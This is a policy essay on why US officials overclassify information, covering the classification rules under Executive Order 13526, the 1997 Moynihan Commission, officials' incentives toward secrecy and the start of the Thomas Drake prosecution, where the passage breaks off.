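# Why US officials overclassify, why it persists, and what that implies for classified frontier AI programs

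## How US government information is classified and released

US officials keep information secret by classifying it as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret when its release could damage national security. They overclassify when they mark information that does not meet that standard, or when they mark it at too high a level or for too long. People both inside and outside the system complain about this. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, oversees classification. In its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), ISOO director Michael Thomas listed overclassification among the longstanding problems that erode public trust and put national security at risk. Some information clearly does need to be classified. An informant may be killed if their name gets out, and an enemy that learns where the gaps in a radar's coverage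 are can fly through them undetected.

### Rules made by presidents

Congress wrote little of the classification system. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*, Franklin Roosevelt issued the first executive order on official secrecy in 1940, and later presidents have largely set the rules through their own orders. The current rules come from President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which replaced Bill Clinton's 1995 order. Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010 (discussed in the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*), but the order still sets the standards.

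A president can therefore rewrite nearly everything described below without a vote in Congress. Donald Trump appears not to have done so by mid-September 2026. A July 9 notice from ISOO, *Updated Department of State Declassification Referral Waiver* (2026), still concerned reviews "required by Executive Order 13526". Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute on September 18, described a system that rests almost exclusively on executive order, and it linked to Obama's order.

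The main exception, as Harper notes, is information about nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 governs it under separate categories, "Restricted Data" and "Formerly Restricted Data", and Obama's order leaves their handling and release to that Act.

Controlled unclassified information is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to restrict. An agency that decides not to classify a paper may still have grounds to keep it from the public. Obama set up a common program for this information in a second order, *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2010).

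### One memo becomes secret

Suppose that in March 2026 a Navy engineer writes a memo reporting that a shipboard radar loses track of small drones in heavy rain. Under Obama's order, she cannot classify information that no one has classified before. If she believes the finding needs protection, the order requires her to safeguard it and promptly send it to the agency with authority over the subject, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

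The decision falls to an original classification authority, an official empowered to decide for the first time that information is secret. (The same phrase names the power itself.) Agencies reported 1,661 delegations of this power for fiscal year 2024, and the head of the radar program, let us say, holds one of them. Apart from his own authority to act, he has to satisfy himself on three points:

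- The government owns the information, produced it or had it produced, or controls it. This condition limits how far officials can classify the research of private AI companies.
- The information belongs to one of eight categories, which include military plans, intelligence sources and methods, foreign relations, and the vulnerabilities of systems.
- Its unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage the national defense or foreign relations, and he can identify or describe that damage.

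He must be able to describe the damage, but the memo itself need carry only a short reason that cites the category.

The level depends on how much damage the official expects disclosure to cause. Confidential is for information whose disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The order gives no scale for distinguishing these degrees of damage, so the official uses his judgment and chooses Secret.

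He also has to set a date or event at which the secrecy ends. If he cannot settle on an earlier date, the default is ten years, and he may go up to 25 if he thinks the information will stay sensitive that long. At this stage, he can exceed 25 years only for information that would reveal a human source or the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. He takes the default, March 2036, and marks each portion of the memo to show whether it is secret.

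The decision then goes into the program's security classification guide, a written list of what the program must classify, at what level and for how long. Staff who have never met the program head will follow the guide, so they will repeat any mistakes in it. In fiscal year 2024 ISOO examined a small sample of nine guides from the Commerce Department, the State Department and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Eight failed to meet at least one of the order's requirements. Two did not list the level for each element of information, and three either gave no specific reasons or left the decision to whoever was using the guide. A different agency had a sound guide, but none of the employees inspectors interviewed there used it or knew it existed.

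The Pentagon wants to replace much of this paperwork. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports that the deputy secretary ordered a trial of AI-aided classification tools in a memo of October 5, 2026. If the trial succeeds, the tools are to become the department's single digital reference for all original classification decisions.

### The marking spreads

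Derivative classification means marking a new document secret because it repeats or draws on information that is already classified. For example, in 2027 an analyst cites the radar finding in a paper on defending ships against drones. She has a security clearance but doesn't need original classification authority to mark the paper secret, and she doesn't have it. Nearly everyone with a clearance can classify documents this way, and the order requires them to respect the original decision and carry its marking forward.

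Her other source is an intelligence report marked secret until 2049. When sources have different declassification dates, the derivative classifier must copy the one that gives the longest period of secrecy, so her whole paper now carries the 2049 date. The memo marks the radar finding for declassification in 2036, but her paper keeps it marked as classified for another thirteen years.

Thousands of cleared staff can then do the same with the memo, her paper, or an email that forwards either one, and none of them has to ask again whether disclosure would do serious damage. At one agency that reported creating hundreds of classified documents, ISOO's inspectors found that most were email replies or forwards.

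### How the memo gets out

In 2035 the Navy still uses the radar. The program head extends the memo's classification to the full 25 years, which he may do if the information still meets the standard for classification. The memo then comes under automatic declassification, which ends the secrecy of records of historical value at 25 years unless they are exempted. If the Archivist of the United States has judged the memo worth keeping permanently, it is declassified on December 31, 2051, even if no one has reviewed it.

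An agency head can exempt specific information on nine grounds, such as that its release would expose a human source, weaken US codes or impair the latest technology in a weapon system. The test is stricter than it was in 2026, when it was enough that disclosure "reasonably could be expected" to do damage. Now release "should clearly and demonstrably be expected" to do one of the listed harms. Exempt records normally come due for declassification at 50 years, and any held longer come due at 75, though agencies can ask to hold specific information even then. ISOO (2026) issued a new list of the approved exemptions at all three ages on August 3. If the memo contains other agencies' information, each of those agencies also reviews it before release. This step, called referral, can add years.

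A historian can seek the memo's release before 2051. Under mandatory declassification review, anyone can ask an agency to review a specific classified record for release if the request describes it well enough for staff to find it with reasonable effort. The Navy must declassify whatever no longer meets the standard for classification, but it can decline to review the memo again if it did so within the past two years. A historian who is refused can appeal first within the agency and then to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), which ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* presents as the final appeal.

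The official who classified the memo can also declassify it at any time while still in the post, as can a successor or a supervisor with the same authority. In exceptional cases, an agency head may release information that still meets the standard for classification if the public interest outweighs the damage. It is unsettled how far a president may stretch such powers. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*, reported fears about Trump's remark on his appointee Bill Pulte, including a former official's warning that indiscriminate release could ruin cyber exploits and get people killed. A leak does not declassify the memo, even if a newspaper prints it.

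### The rules against marking too much

Under Obama's order, an official who has significant doubt about the need to classify something must leave it unclassified, and one who doubts the level must choose the lower one. Clinton's order also contained the first rule when he issued it in 1995. But Obama's order states that this rule creates no rights that a court could review, so a citizen cannot use it to sue an official who classifies when in doubt. Some other provisions favor secrecy. Officials must presume that unauthorized disclosure of a foreign government's information causes damage, and they may classify a compilation of harmless items that together reveal something harmful.

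Officials may not classify information, or keep it classified, to hide violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error. They also may not do so to prevent embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. These bans are hard to apply because they depend on the official's motive. For example, a memo reporting that a radar fails in the rain would embarrass the people who bought it, but it would also help an enemy. The program head can lawfully mark the memo Secret to keep it from the enemy, and a reader can't tell from the marking whether he was actually trying to avoid embarrassment.

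Under the order, anyone with authorized access who believes in good faith that a marking is wrong is "encouraged and expected" to challenge it. Agencies must provide an impartial review, protect the challenger from retribution and allow an appeal to ISCAP. The analyst could have challenged the marking in 2027 if she thought the radar finding was harmless. One such appeal, from the National Security Agency, reached ISCAP in fiscal year 2024. The panel upheld the classification but told the agency to mark the individual portions more precisely.

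The order's sanctions clause sets the same possible penalties for people who knowingly, willfully or negligently disclose properly classified information and for people who classify information in violation of the order. These penalties are reprimand, suspension without pay, removal, loss of classification authority and loss of access to classified information. At a minimum, supervisors must remove classification authority from anyone who shows reckless disregard or a pattern of error in applying the classification standards. But the agency chooses the penalty, and the secrets in question are often its own.

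### Who can overrule an agency

ISOO has the broadest reach of the three bodies that oversee the system. It issues binding directives, inspects agencies on site and hears complaints from anyone. If ISOO's director finds that information is classified in violation of the order, the director can require the agency to declassify it. The agency can appeal to the President, and the information stays classified during the appeal. ISOO cannot punish violations and instead reports them to the agency's leadership, which decides what to do. Its reach is also modest in practice, with five on-site inspections in fiscal year 2024.

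ISCAP decides individual cases. Six senior officials sit on it, one each from the Justice, State and Defense departments, the National Security Advisor's staff, the office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Archives. The CIA may add a voting member when its own information is at issue. The panel rules on challenges to markings and on refusals of mandatory declassification review, and it approves or denies exemptions from automatic declassification. It cannot search for overclassified records on its own initiative. It takes an appeal only after the requester has exhausted the agency's own procedure. The issue must not be pending in court, and neither a court nor the panel may have reviewed the information in the past two years. An agency head can also appeal the panel's decisions to the President.

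Congress created the Public Interest Declassification Board (PIDB) in 2000 to promote the fullest possible public access to the record of major national security decisions. The President appoints five of its nine members, and congressional leaders appoint the other four. The board advises on policy and recommends records of extraordinary public interest for declassification, but it cannot release anything itself, and the executive branch does not have to follow its advice.

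### Three forms of overclassification

Obama's order requires training in how to avoid "over-classification" but does not define the word. Its rules imply three kinds of fault, and the radar memo could have any of them. If the memo recorded only that it rained during the test, classifying it at all would be wrong, because its release could do no damage. If the program head stamped the real finding Top Secret when he expected serious but not exceptionally grave damage, the level would be too high. If the Navy scraps the radar in 2040 and the memo stays secret until 2051, the secrecy lasts too long, because officials must declassify information as soon as it no longer meets the standard. This last fault can occur even if the memo was marked correctly, because nobody reviewed it later.

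An outsider cannot observe any of the three directly, because judging a marking requires reading the document, and the marking bars outsiders from doing so. Sometimes even the existence of a record is secret, and an agency may then refuse to confirm or deny that it has one. Counts of classified documents do not help much, because they include both justified and unjustified classifications. Even ISOO's inspectors have to read documents to tell whether officials have marked them too high or too low, and they aim to read about one percent of the derivatively classified documents an agency reports.

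Released records are also imperfect evidence. They are not a random sample, since they came out because someone requested them or because their classification period ended. A record that looks harmless on release doesn't prove that the official who first classified it was wrong. The radar finding would look harmless in 2051 even if it was dangerous in 2026. The classification standard requires a forecast of the damage disclosure would cause, which is never tested if the secret holds, and two careful readers with full access can disagree about it. Harper points out that the CIA not infrequently overrules the State Department after State has approved a document for release.

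## What the Moynihan Commission found in 1997

In 1994 Congress created a commission to study government secrecy, the second it had set up by law for that purpose. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a New York Democrat, chaired it. Congress asked the commission to find ways to reduce the volume of classified information, so that officials could better protect what needed to be secret, and to review how people get security clearances. After two years of work, the Moynihan Commission sent the President and Congress its *Report of the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy* (1997).

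Relyea (1998) described the commission's membership for the Congressional Research Service in *Managing Secrecy*. President Clinton appointed four of the twelve members, including John Deutch, then Director of Central Intelligence. The leaders of both parties in Congress chose the other eight, among them Jesse Helms, a conservative Republican senator; Martin Faga, who had run the country's spy satellite agency; and Moynihan. The vice chairman was Larry Combest, a Texas Republican who also chaired the House intelligence committee. All twelve approved the commission's 16 recommendations, so people who had run secret programs supported its criticism of the system.

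The Moynihan Commission heard witnesses, met with defense contractors, interviewed agency officials, and held a roundtable at the National Archives with historians, journalists and a nuclear laboratory scientist. Its staff also read about 100 classified documents at the National Security Agency. But the commission did not try to measure how much classification was unnecessary, and it doubted that anyone could. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) had estimated that one to ten percent of classified documents were needlessly classified, while a former senior official of the National Security Council thought that only a tenth of classification protected legitimate secrets. The commission's findings about incentives therefore rest mostly on testimony and examples.

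### Secrecy as regulation

The Moynihan Commission's *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* opens with its central idea, that secrecy is a form of government regulation. Unlike ordinary regulation, secrecy governs what people may know rather than what they may do, and the public can't see how far it extends or what it covers.

In his *Chairman's Foreword*, Moynihan contrasted secrecy with ordinary regulations. The government has published these in the Federal Register since the 1930s, and since 1946 citizens have had a legal procedure for questioning them and challenging them in court. A factory owner who thinks a pollution rule goes too far can read it, complain to a member of Congress and sue. Someone who would benefit from reading a secret report usually doesn't know it exists. Americans complain constantly about overregulation, and Moynihan thought they would complain about secrecy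 too if they could see it.

Pressure for reform from inside the government is also weak. The Moynihan Commission quoted a senior official, who had helped draft an earlier executive order, as saying that the agencies contained "no institutional advocates for reform of the classification process". Agencies also gain from keeping secrets from each other. Moynihan compared the government to a market where agencies hold on to secrets until they get something in return. His main example was VENONA, the Army project that decoded Soviet spy messages in the 1940s. The Soviets learned of the project from an American cipher clerk in 1948, but the CIA only heard of it in 1952, apparently because the Army and the FBI did not trust the agency with their secrets.

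The commission concluded that the system would perpetuate itself unless someone outside it intervened.

### A stricter order with the same incentives

Clinton's 1995 order was meant to restrain classifiers. Besides the rule against classifying when in significant doubt, it required original classification authorities to put their names on what they classified and state a reason. It also required agencies to rate these officials on how they managed classified information. The commission agreed that the order placed a greater burden on anyone who wanted to classify information, but found that "existing incentives still tend to promote secrecy over openness".

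One reason was that the new duties fell mainly on a small group. The Moynihan Commission's *Rethinking Classification*, the second chapter of the report, counted fewer than 5,400 original classification authorities in 1995, down from almost 60,000 in the early 1970s. They made only six percent of classification decisions, although the guides they wrote shaped many of the rest. Derivative classifiers, who could be any of about two million officials and another million people in industry, made the other 94 percent. Most of them had little or no formal training, and few agencies rated them on their markings. Many did not realize they were classifying anything. If nobody can trace a marking to the person who made it, that person has little reason to wonder whether it is justified.

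The figure of three million was an ISOO official's estimate of how many people were able to classify, and nobody knew how many of them actually did. Moynihan also stretched a number when he asked whether officials could really have created some 400,000 secrets in 1995 whose disclosure would cause exceptionally grave damage. About 374,000 of those Top Secret designations were derivative, so most were not new secrets, and 21,871 were original.

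Enforcement was also weak. ISOO inspected no agency's classified documents on site between 1994 and late 1996, and it had only ever sent an agency one formal report on abuse of classification. Officials who disliked an order could also wait for the next president to replace it. Agencies had not fully carried out the declassification rules in Jimmy Carter's 1978 order when Ronald Reagan scaled them back in 1982. Clinton's order had been in effect for less than a year and a half when the commission reported, so it was early to judge the results.

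However, the commission also reported some evidence that secrecy was declining. The number of classification decisions had fallen to its lowest level since ISOO began counting in 1979. The intelligence agencies had cut their special compartments, which restrict access more tightly than an ordinary marking, from an estimated 800 in the late 1980s to about 300. The incentives to overclassify evidently did not stop agencies from reducing secrecy when their leaders wanted to.

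### Weighing the benefits but not the costs

In the second chapter of its report, the commission argued that officials considered the benefits of classifying information without giving equal weight to the drawbacks. Clinton's order, like Obama's later one, required officials to check that the information fell into an eligible category and that disclosing it would likely damage national security, but not to consider the drawbacks of keeping it secret. In practice, many officials skipped the damage check and classified everything in the category.

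Those burdens mostly fall on other people. Someone has to store and guard the document, investigate everyone who needs to read it, remove the sensitive parts if it has to circulate more widely, and review it for release decades later. In the earlier example of the radar that fails in heavy rain, the program head must be able to describe the damage a leak would do, but nobody asks him about the damage if an engineer designing another ship never sees the finding.

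In some of the commission's examples, officials classified material with almost no thought. One intelligence agency classified a memo inviting employees to bring their families to visit, because the person who signed it was under cover. The agency could have left out the name and sent the memo unclassified. When commission staff asked at meetings why certain slides were classified, one answer was "This is just the way we prepare our materials."

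The commission called the attitude behind such decisions risk avoidance, or trying to prevent every possible loss. It wanted agencies to practice risk management instead, by concentrating their limited resources on the secrets whose loss would do the most harm. The Joint Security Commission, set up by the Secretary of Defense and the Director of Central Intelligence, had urged the same change in 1994. *Classification Management*, a chapter of its report, repeated a general's complaint that the system was like using a hundred players to guard every blade of grass on a baseball field when four could protect home plate. Agencies did sometimes manage risk well. From 1995, they distributed about 95 percent of one major type of satellite imagery at the Secret level instead of inside a tightly restricted compartment, which let many more military users see it.

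The Moynihan Commission wanted officials to consider four things when deciding whether to classify information: how vulnerable it was, how valuable it would be to an adversary, how much it would cost to protect, and how the public would benefit from knowing it. But an official who wants to classify something can complete the extra paperwork and still do so, and the commission conceded that definitions alone would not stop someone determined to classify.

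### What agencies did with old secrets

The commission found the same caution in declassification. In the report's third chapter, *Common Sense Declassification and Public Access*, it observed that many officials said they practiced risk management when they reviewed old records, but their approach often looked more like absolute risk avoidance. A decades-old analysis of a foreign country's politics might endanger nobody, but keeping it classified was easier than releasing it.

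Many officials did not think that giving the public access to records was part of their agency's job. One agency employee told the commission that some colleagues regarded people who asked for records as "the enemy" and felt that giving them access "is not what we get paid for". Other evidence fits this one person's description. At a meeting of officials responsible for carrying out Clinton's order, much of the discussion was about how to escape its requirements. Many of the people reviewing records had trained only in security, and at one Energy Department laboratory, many applicants for classification officer jobs were security guards seeking promotion.

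The commission estimated that the government held more than 1.5 billion pages of classified records that were at least 25 years old. Agencies planned to review about 719 million of them under the automatic declassification rules of Executive Order 12958 and to exempt the rest. A little over a year after the order took effect, they had declassified about 57 million pages. The commission warned that its estimate might be too high because agencies had mostly counted boxes, and some boxes held duplicates, objects such as shoes, or a single classified document among many unclassified ones.

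Agencies often blamed cost for delays in releasing records, an excuse the commission did not fully accept. Reviewing records line by line could cost a dollar or more per page. In 1994, however, the National Archives and other agencies withheld the most sensitive groups of files from a large collection and released 40 million of the remaining pages for less than $400 per million pages. The commission found no indication that the release included anything harmful.

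### Four decades of the same complaint

The Coolidge Committee had found much the same in 1956. Its members, a former assistant secretary of defense and four retired senior officers, investigated the Pentagon for three months. The Secretary of Defense had asked them how to stop leaks, but they also found that overclassification had reached "serious proportions". The committee explained that subordinates could be severely criticized for letting sensitive information out but were rarely criticized for protecting too much, so they played it safe. It added that classifying a document was quick but declassifying it was tedious.

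The Moynihan Commission's *Major Reviews of the U.S. Secrecy System*, an appendix to the report, summarized what later bodies had found:

- The Wright Commission of 1957, the only earlier commission on secrecy that Congress had created by law, warned that overclassification was a danger to national security. It also wanted to make it a crime for journalists to publish classified information.
- A House subcommittee under John Moss concluded in 1958 that the Pentagon overclassified largely because it punished people for classifying too little but not for classifying too much.
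- The Seitz Task Force, a group of Pentagon science advisers, estimated in 1970 that perhaps 90 percent of the classification of scientific and technical information could be eliminated.
- The Joint Security Commission found the system inefficient, inequitable and too expensive in 1994.

These findings are hard to attribute to a dislike of secrecy, because the Coolidge Committee was looking for leakers and the Wright Commission wanted to prosecute the press. The same complaint also continued after the Cold War and through several executive orders, which suggests that no single president's rules caused the problem.

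But these repeated findings do not show how much overclassification there was. The Coolidge Committee based its conclusions on conversations with about fifty people, and the Seitz figure was an estimate for one kind of information. The reports were also not fully independent, because later panels read the earlier ones and the Moynihan Commission quoted the Coolidge Committee in its opening pages. At least one official review disagreed. In 1995 the Pentagon's inspector general judged the department's classification process "fundamentally sound" and denied that needless classification explained the size of the department's classified holdings.

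The panels also disagreed about how to reduce overclassification. The Coolidge Committee saw no fault in the laws or executive orders and called for senior officials to enforce better discipline. The Joint Security Commission blamed complexity and proposed replacing the three levels of classification with one. The Moynihan Commission found no evidence that fewer levels would mean less classification, and thought the system lacked a foundation in law.

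### What became of the recommendations

The commission's main proposal was a statute, which a new president could not replace by executive order. Under it, officials could classify information only if they had a demonstrable need to protect it, and had to weigh that need against the public benefit of disclosure. Classification would end after ten years unless the agency certified that the particular information still needed protection. After 30 years, all information would be declassified unless its release would demonstrably harm a person or an ongoing government activity. A national declassification center would coordinate the release of old records, with an advisory panel to represent the public.

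On May 7, 1997, commissioners Moynihan and Helms introduced the proposal in the Senate as the Government Secrecy Act, and commissioners Lee Hamilton and Combest introduced it in the House. Relyea reports that the Republican and Democratic leaders of the Senate both cosponsored the bill, and that a Senate committee approved a rewritten version in June 1998. This version would have allowed classification only when the expected harm outweighed the public interest in disclosure, and it would have moved ISOO into the Executive Office of the President with stronger powers. It would also have barred courts from reviewing classification decisions. The bill was awaiting a vote by the full Senate in July, but Congress never enacted it.

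Relyea wrote that opponents could say the bill intruded on the President's powers as commander in chief. Supporters could answer that Congress had already legislated on nuclear secrets and intelligence sources without constitutional trouble. Relyea also noted that the original text defined national security as "the national defense or foreign relations of the United States", which was so broad that it might not have excluded much.

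Parts of the plan survived in weaker forms. In 2000, Congress created the PIDB, which was similar to the advisory panel the commission had wanted, but did not pass the statute that was supposed to accompany it. In 2009, Obama's executive order established the National Declassification Center at the National Archives, where the commission had said it should go. A later president could abolish the center because it rests on an executive order. Even the commission's version of the center would have left the final decision on each record with the agencies, which had few incentives to release anything.

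Obama's order allows a longer initial classification period than the commission proposed, because officials can set 25 years from the start. Automatic declassification, with exemptions, comes five years sooner than the commission's 30-year limit. But the order still doesn't require officials to weigh the public benefit of disclosure before classifying something, which the commission recommended because officials were ignoring the harms of secrecy.

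### Combest's defense of secrecy

In the *Vice Chairman's Foreword*, Combest agreed that the government classified too much information and kept it secret for too long, but he thought the commission leaned too far toward openness. If the system had to lean one way, he wrote, "it should err on the side of secrecy", because a mistaken release could do irreparable harm and lead to deaths. This is hard to reconcile with the statute he supported, which told officials not to classify when they had significant doubt.

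His best argument was that the government has a moral duty to protect informants who risk their lives to help it, and that removing their names from a document may not be enough. A hostile intelligence service that reads thousands of released pages may work out how the United States gathers information and what it most wants to know, even if each page looks harmless. Future informants may then refuse to talk. The commission's evidence from the release of 40 million pages doesn't fully answer this, because reviewers can check whether they released a name by mistake but may never learn what an enemy inferred from the released pages.

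Combest also thought rapid mass declassification would serve historians and researchers more than taxpayers as a whole, and would take trained specialists away from more important intelligence work. He preferred to release records on subjects of public or historical importance first. He supported legislation but worried that Congress might weaken it until it only created the illusion of reform. He also thought no statute could replace good leadership and sound judgment.

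### Aftergood's criticism

Steven Aftergood directed the Project on Government Secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists and had spent years pressing agencies to release records. He raised a different objection in *The Perils of Keeping Secrets*, a 1999 review in Issues in Science and Technology of Moynihan's later book on the history of secrecy. Aftergood admired the history but thought Moynihan had overlooked the declassification already under way. Agencies had declassified about 400 million pages in two years under Clinton's order, roughly a fifth of the backlog. Under Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary, the Energy Department had declassified more since 1993 than in the previous five decades combined.

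Most of this effort had started inside the executive branch, and Congress had resisted much of it. Both houses voted in 1997 against declassifying the total intelligence budget, and in 1998 Congress suspended automatic declassification for at least several months. Aftergood therefore doubted that a statute was the solution, since Congress at the time might easily write one that promoted secrecy. He also noted that the Atomic Energy Act had long required continuous review of nuclear secrets for release, yet hundreds of millions of pages had still accumulated.

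The criticism applies better to the book than to the commission's report, which praised O'Leary's department at some length. The commission wrote that pressure from the public, the press and Congress had forced every major release it described. Aftergood gave the executive branch more credit overall, but traced several famous releases, including VENONA, to long campaigns by public interest groups that had sued agencies or threatened to.

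Both accounts fit the commission's view of incentives, which concerns the officials who mark and review documents. A president or cabinet secretary can want openness for reasons those officials do not share. The 400 million pages came out after Clinton set a deadline and made release the default.

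## What an official gains and risks, and the Thomas Drake case

Officials decide whether to mark new documents as classified and, years later, whether to release old ones. *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability* (Goitein and Shapiro, 2011) lists the incentives that push them toward secrecy, drawing on earlier inquiries, inspection reports and conversations with officials. Goitein and Shapiro wrote it for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University that argues for less government secrecy. Goitein (2023) updated the list in testimony to a Senate committee.

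### Marking a new document

Almost all the penalties are for disclosing information rather than overclassifying it. An official who lets sensitive information out can lose a clearance or a job, and everyone with a clearance signs an agreement listing the criminal laws they may break if they disclose secrets. Goitein and Shapiro found no sign that anyone had ever lost a job or classification authority for overclassifying, and Goitein told the Senate the same in March 2023. A former FBI official called it "a truism that no one ever got in trouble for over-classifying".

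This was true even though presidents had made the written rules stricter. Under Nixon's 1972 order, officials faced only a reprimand, and only for repeated abuse. Carter's 1978 order added suspension and removal for officials who overclassified knowingly and willfully, and the current order also covers negligence. But agencies rarely look for offenders. They have to inspect their classified documents, though they don't have to find out which employees overclassify. When ISOO visited eighteen agencies in fiscal year 2005, seven had no inspection program, and seven others had programs that did not include reading any classified documents.

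Classifying a document also saves time. In the earlier example, the head of the radar program can't safely leave the engineer's memo unclassified until he has worked out who might exploit the finding and how. He is supposed to do the same thinking before he marks it Secret, but nobody makes him write the answer down. Former officials from the Office of the Secretary of Defense admitted that, under tight deadlines, they had classified nearly everything they wrote before a decision was made.

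A classification marking can also make a document look important. A retired intelligence official told the journalist Ted Gup that unclassified papers sank to the bottom of busy officials' piles, and that readers who ignored a paper also ignored its author. A general told one secrecy expert that he read only Top Secret documents.

Agencies sometimes use classification against each other. Former intelligence officers told the Washington Post that the CIA had raised the classification of some of its most sensitive information so that staff at the National Counterterrorism Center could not see it.

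Secrecy can also shield officials from people who might stop or embarrass them. In the 1960s, an FBI official marked material from the wiretapping of Martin Luther King Jr. Top Secret to reduce the risk that someone would leak it to King. He also worried that the Attorney General might reprimand King over it and that the source would then stop yielding information. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, decided that the Attorney General did not need a copy. In 1947, an official of the Atomic Energy Commission told staff to classify documents about human radiation experiments as Secret if the documents might upset the public or lead to lawsuits.

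A colleague who notices a needless marking has little reason to object. A challenge goes to an official with original classification authority over the subject, who may be the person who made the marking. Obama's order forbids retaliation, but it can't stop colleagues from treating the challenger as a snitch, and it offers no reward for being right. Many employees did not know they could object. Goitein and Shapiro counted 722 formal challenges in fiscal year 2010, against nearly 77 million classification decisions. Some of the 722 came from people who thought unclassified information should be classified.

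### Releasing an old one

A reviewer deciding whether to release a 25-year-old record faces some of the same pressures. If a release goes badly, investigators can ask who approved it. Goitein told the Senate that no official wants to be responsible for releasing information that leads to the next terrorist attack, however remote the possibility. The harm from needless secrecy is spread over many people, who can seldom trace it to one official. A historian who needed the record, for example, will probably never learn who withheld it.

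Releasing a record also takes longer than withholding it. According to Goitein, agencies often review records on a "pass-fail" basis. The reviewer stops at the first exempt word, and the whole record stays secret, usually until the next review at 50 years, when someone has to read all of it again. The reviewer could black out the word and release the rest, but that would take more of their own time, and someone else will do the second review. Referring records to other agencies adds to the delay, since one cautious agency can hold up what the others would release.

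Some motives for classifying a new document probably weaken as the document ages. By 2051, the people who bought the faulty radar will have retired and few officials will care who controls the finding, but the reviewer will still have a career to protect.

Herbert Lin, then chief scientist of the National Research Council's computer science board, noted in *A Proposal to Reduce Government Overclassification of Information Related to National Security* (2014) that an agency can sometimes gain from openness. He cited Aftergood's argument that agencies have released records to answer critics or correct errors, including files on the Kennedy assassination and the supposed Roswell crash of 1947.

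Secrecy can also hurt an agency. The National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk for years before Edward Snowden exposed the program in 2013. James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, said afterward that the government would have avoided the trouble if it had been open about the program from the start. But these gains and losses mostly affect an agency's leaders, and a reviewer will seldom get credit for the agency's better reputation.

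### When release pays

Two inequalities show how an official can have good reason to withhold a record that the public would be better off seeing. Let *V* be the value of the record to the public, *D* the damage if its release does harm, and *q* the chance that it does. On average, society gains from release when

*V* > *qD*

The official weighs different things. Let *r* be any reward for releasing the record, and *k* any cost the official bears for withholding it. On the other side, *e* is the effort of reviewing and releasing it, *b* is the chance of being blamed, and *B* is what the blame would cost the official. The official gains from release only when

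*r* + *k* > *e* + *bB*

In an invented example, a record is worth $100 to the public, and releasing it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $10, so society gains $90 from release. Reviewing the record costs the official $15 worth of effort. The official also faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of blame that would cost $200,000 in lost career prospects, which adds an expected $20. With no reward for release (*r*) and no cost for withholding (*k*), the official expects to lose $35 by releasing the record, and so keeps it secret. Release becomes worthwhile for the official only when *r* and *k* together exceed $35. Even if the official's effort is counted as a public cost, society would gain $75 from the release.

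In this example, blame is ten times more likely than damage, because superiors may be angry about a release that hurt nobody. An official can reach this result without disliking openness or having anything to hide.

The official's inequality does not include the record's value to the public. Even if the record were worth $1 million to the public, the official would lose $35 by releasing it. A promise that nobody will be blamed would remove $20 of that loss, but the $15 of effort would remain, so the official would still withhold the record.

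A flat reward for release would cause a different problem by encouraging officials to release harmful records too. If an agency paid $36 for each record released, the official would release this one. But the official would also release a record with an expected damage of $1,000 and a public value of $100, if the effort and expected blame were the same. In practice, a more dangerous release probably carries more blame, so the fear of blame discourages some harmful releases. The risk of encouraging such releases is also a reason for laws to reward accurate marking instead of openness as such.

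The two inequalities often lead to the same decision. Suppose a record names a living informant, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that releasing it would do $10 million of damage. The expected damage is $100,000, far more than the record's $100 value to the public, so an official who withholds it out of fear for their career still makes the right decision.

The same reasoning applies to a new document, where *e* is the effort of working out that it is harmless and *k* is the trouble of marking it, which is close to zero when the software offers a menu. Goitein and Shapiro proposed raising *k* by requiring officials to explain each marking on a short electronic form, with up to ten extra days in urgent cases, and by having inspectors audit markings and penalize officials who repeatedly did badly. They also proposed lowering the expected blame by protecting people who left something unmarked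 because their instructions were ambiguous. People who successfully challenged a marking would receive small cash awards.

The inequalities leave out conscience. An official who cares about the public's right to know takes some satisfaction in releasing a useful record, and one who worries about informants dreads exposing them. Money is also a crude measure of a lost life or a better informed public. The example shows only that ordinary incentives can lead an honest official to keep too much secret.

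### The email in Thomas Drake's house

The case of Thomas Drake, a former senior NSA executive, tested how willing the government was to punish wrongful classification under the sanctions clause in Obama's order.

The government suspected Drake of leaking to a reporter. A federal grand jury indicted him on ten felony counts of willfully retaining classified information, obstructing justice and making false statements. The Department of Justice announced the indictment on April 15, 2010, in *Former NSA Senior Executive Charged with Illegally Retaining Classified Information, Obstructing Justice*. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out in *Former Official Indicted for Mishandling Classified Info* that prosecutors did not charge him with disclosing anything.

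One of the felony charges rested on an email found in Drake's home, titled "What a Wonderful Success". Nakashima (2012), in *Ex-federal official calls U.S. classification system ‘dysfunctional’*, described it as a two-page message that included praise from the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, for employees working on a program. Two paragraphs were marked Secret, one of which praised the program and discussed getting members of Congress to see how it worked.

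The NSA gave two explanations for the marking, both in FAS's *Defense, Critique of NSA Classification Action Released*. In a letter of November 29, 2010, it said the email revealed technical details of its capabilities and a specific level of effort. In a second letter, of March 7, 2011, it said the email also discussed a malicious attack on a government computer system. The agency argued that knowing whether such an attack had succeeded could help an adversary find weak points and better target the next one. The NSA had already declassified the email in 2010, while the prosecution was still under way.

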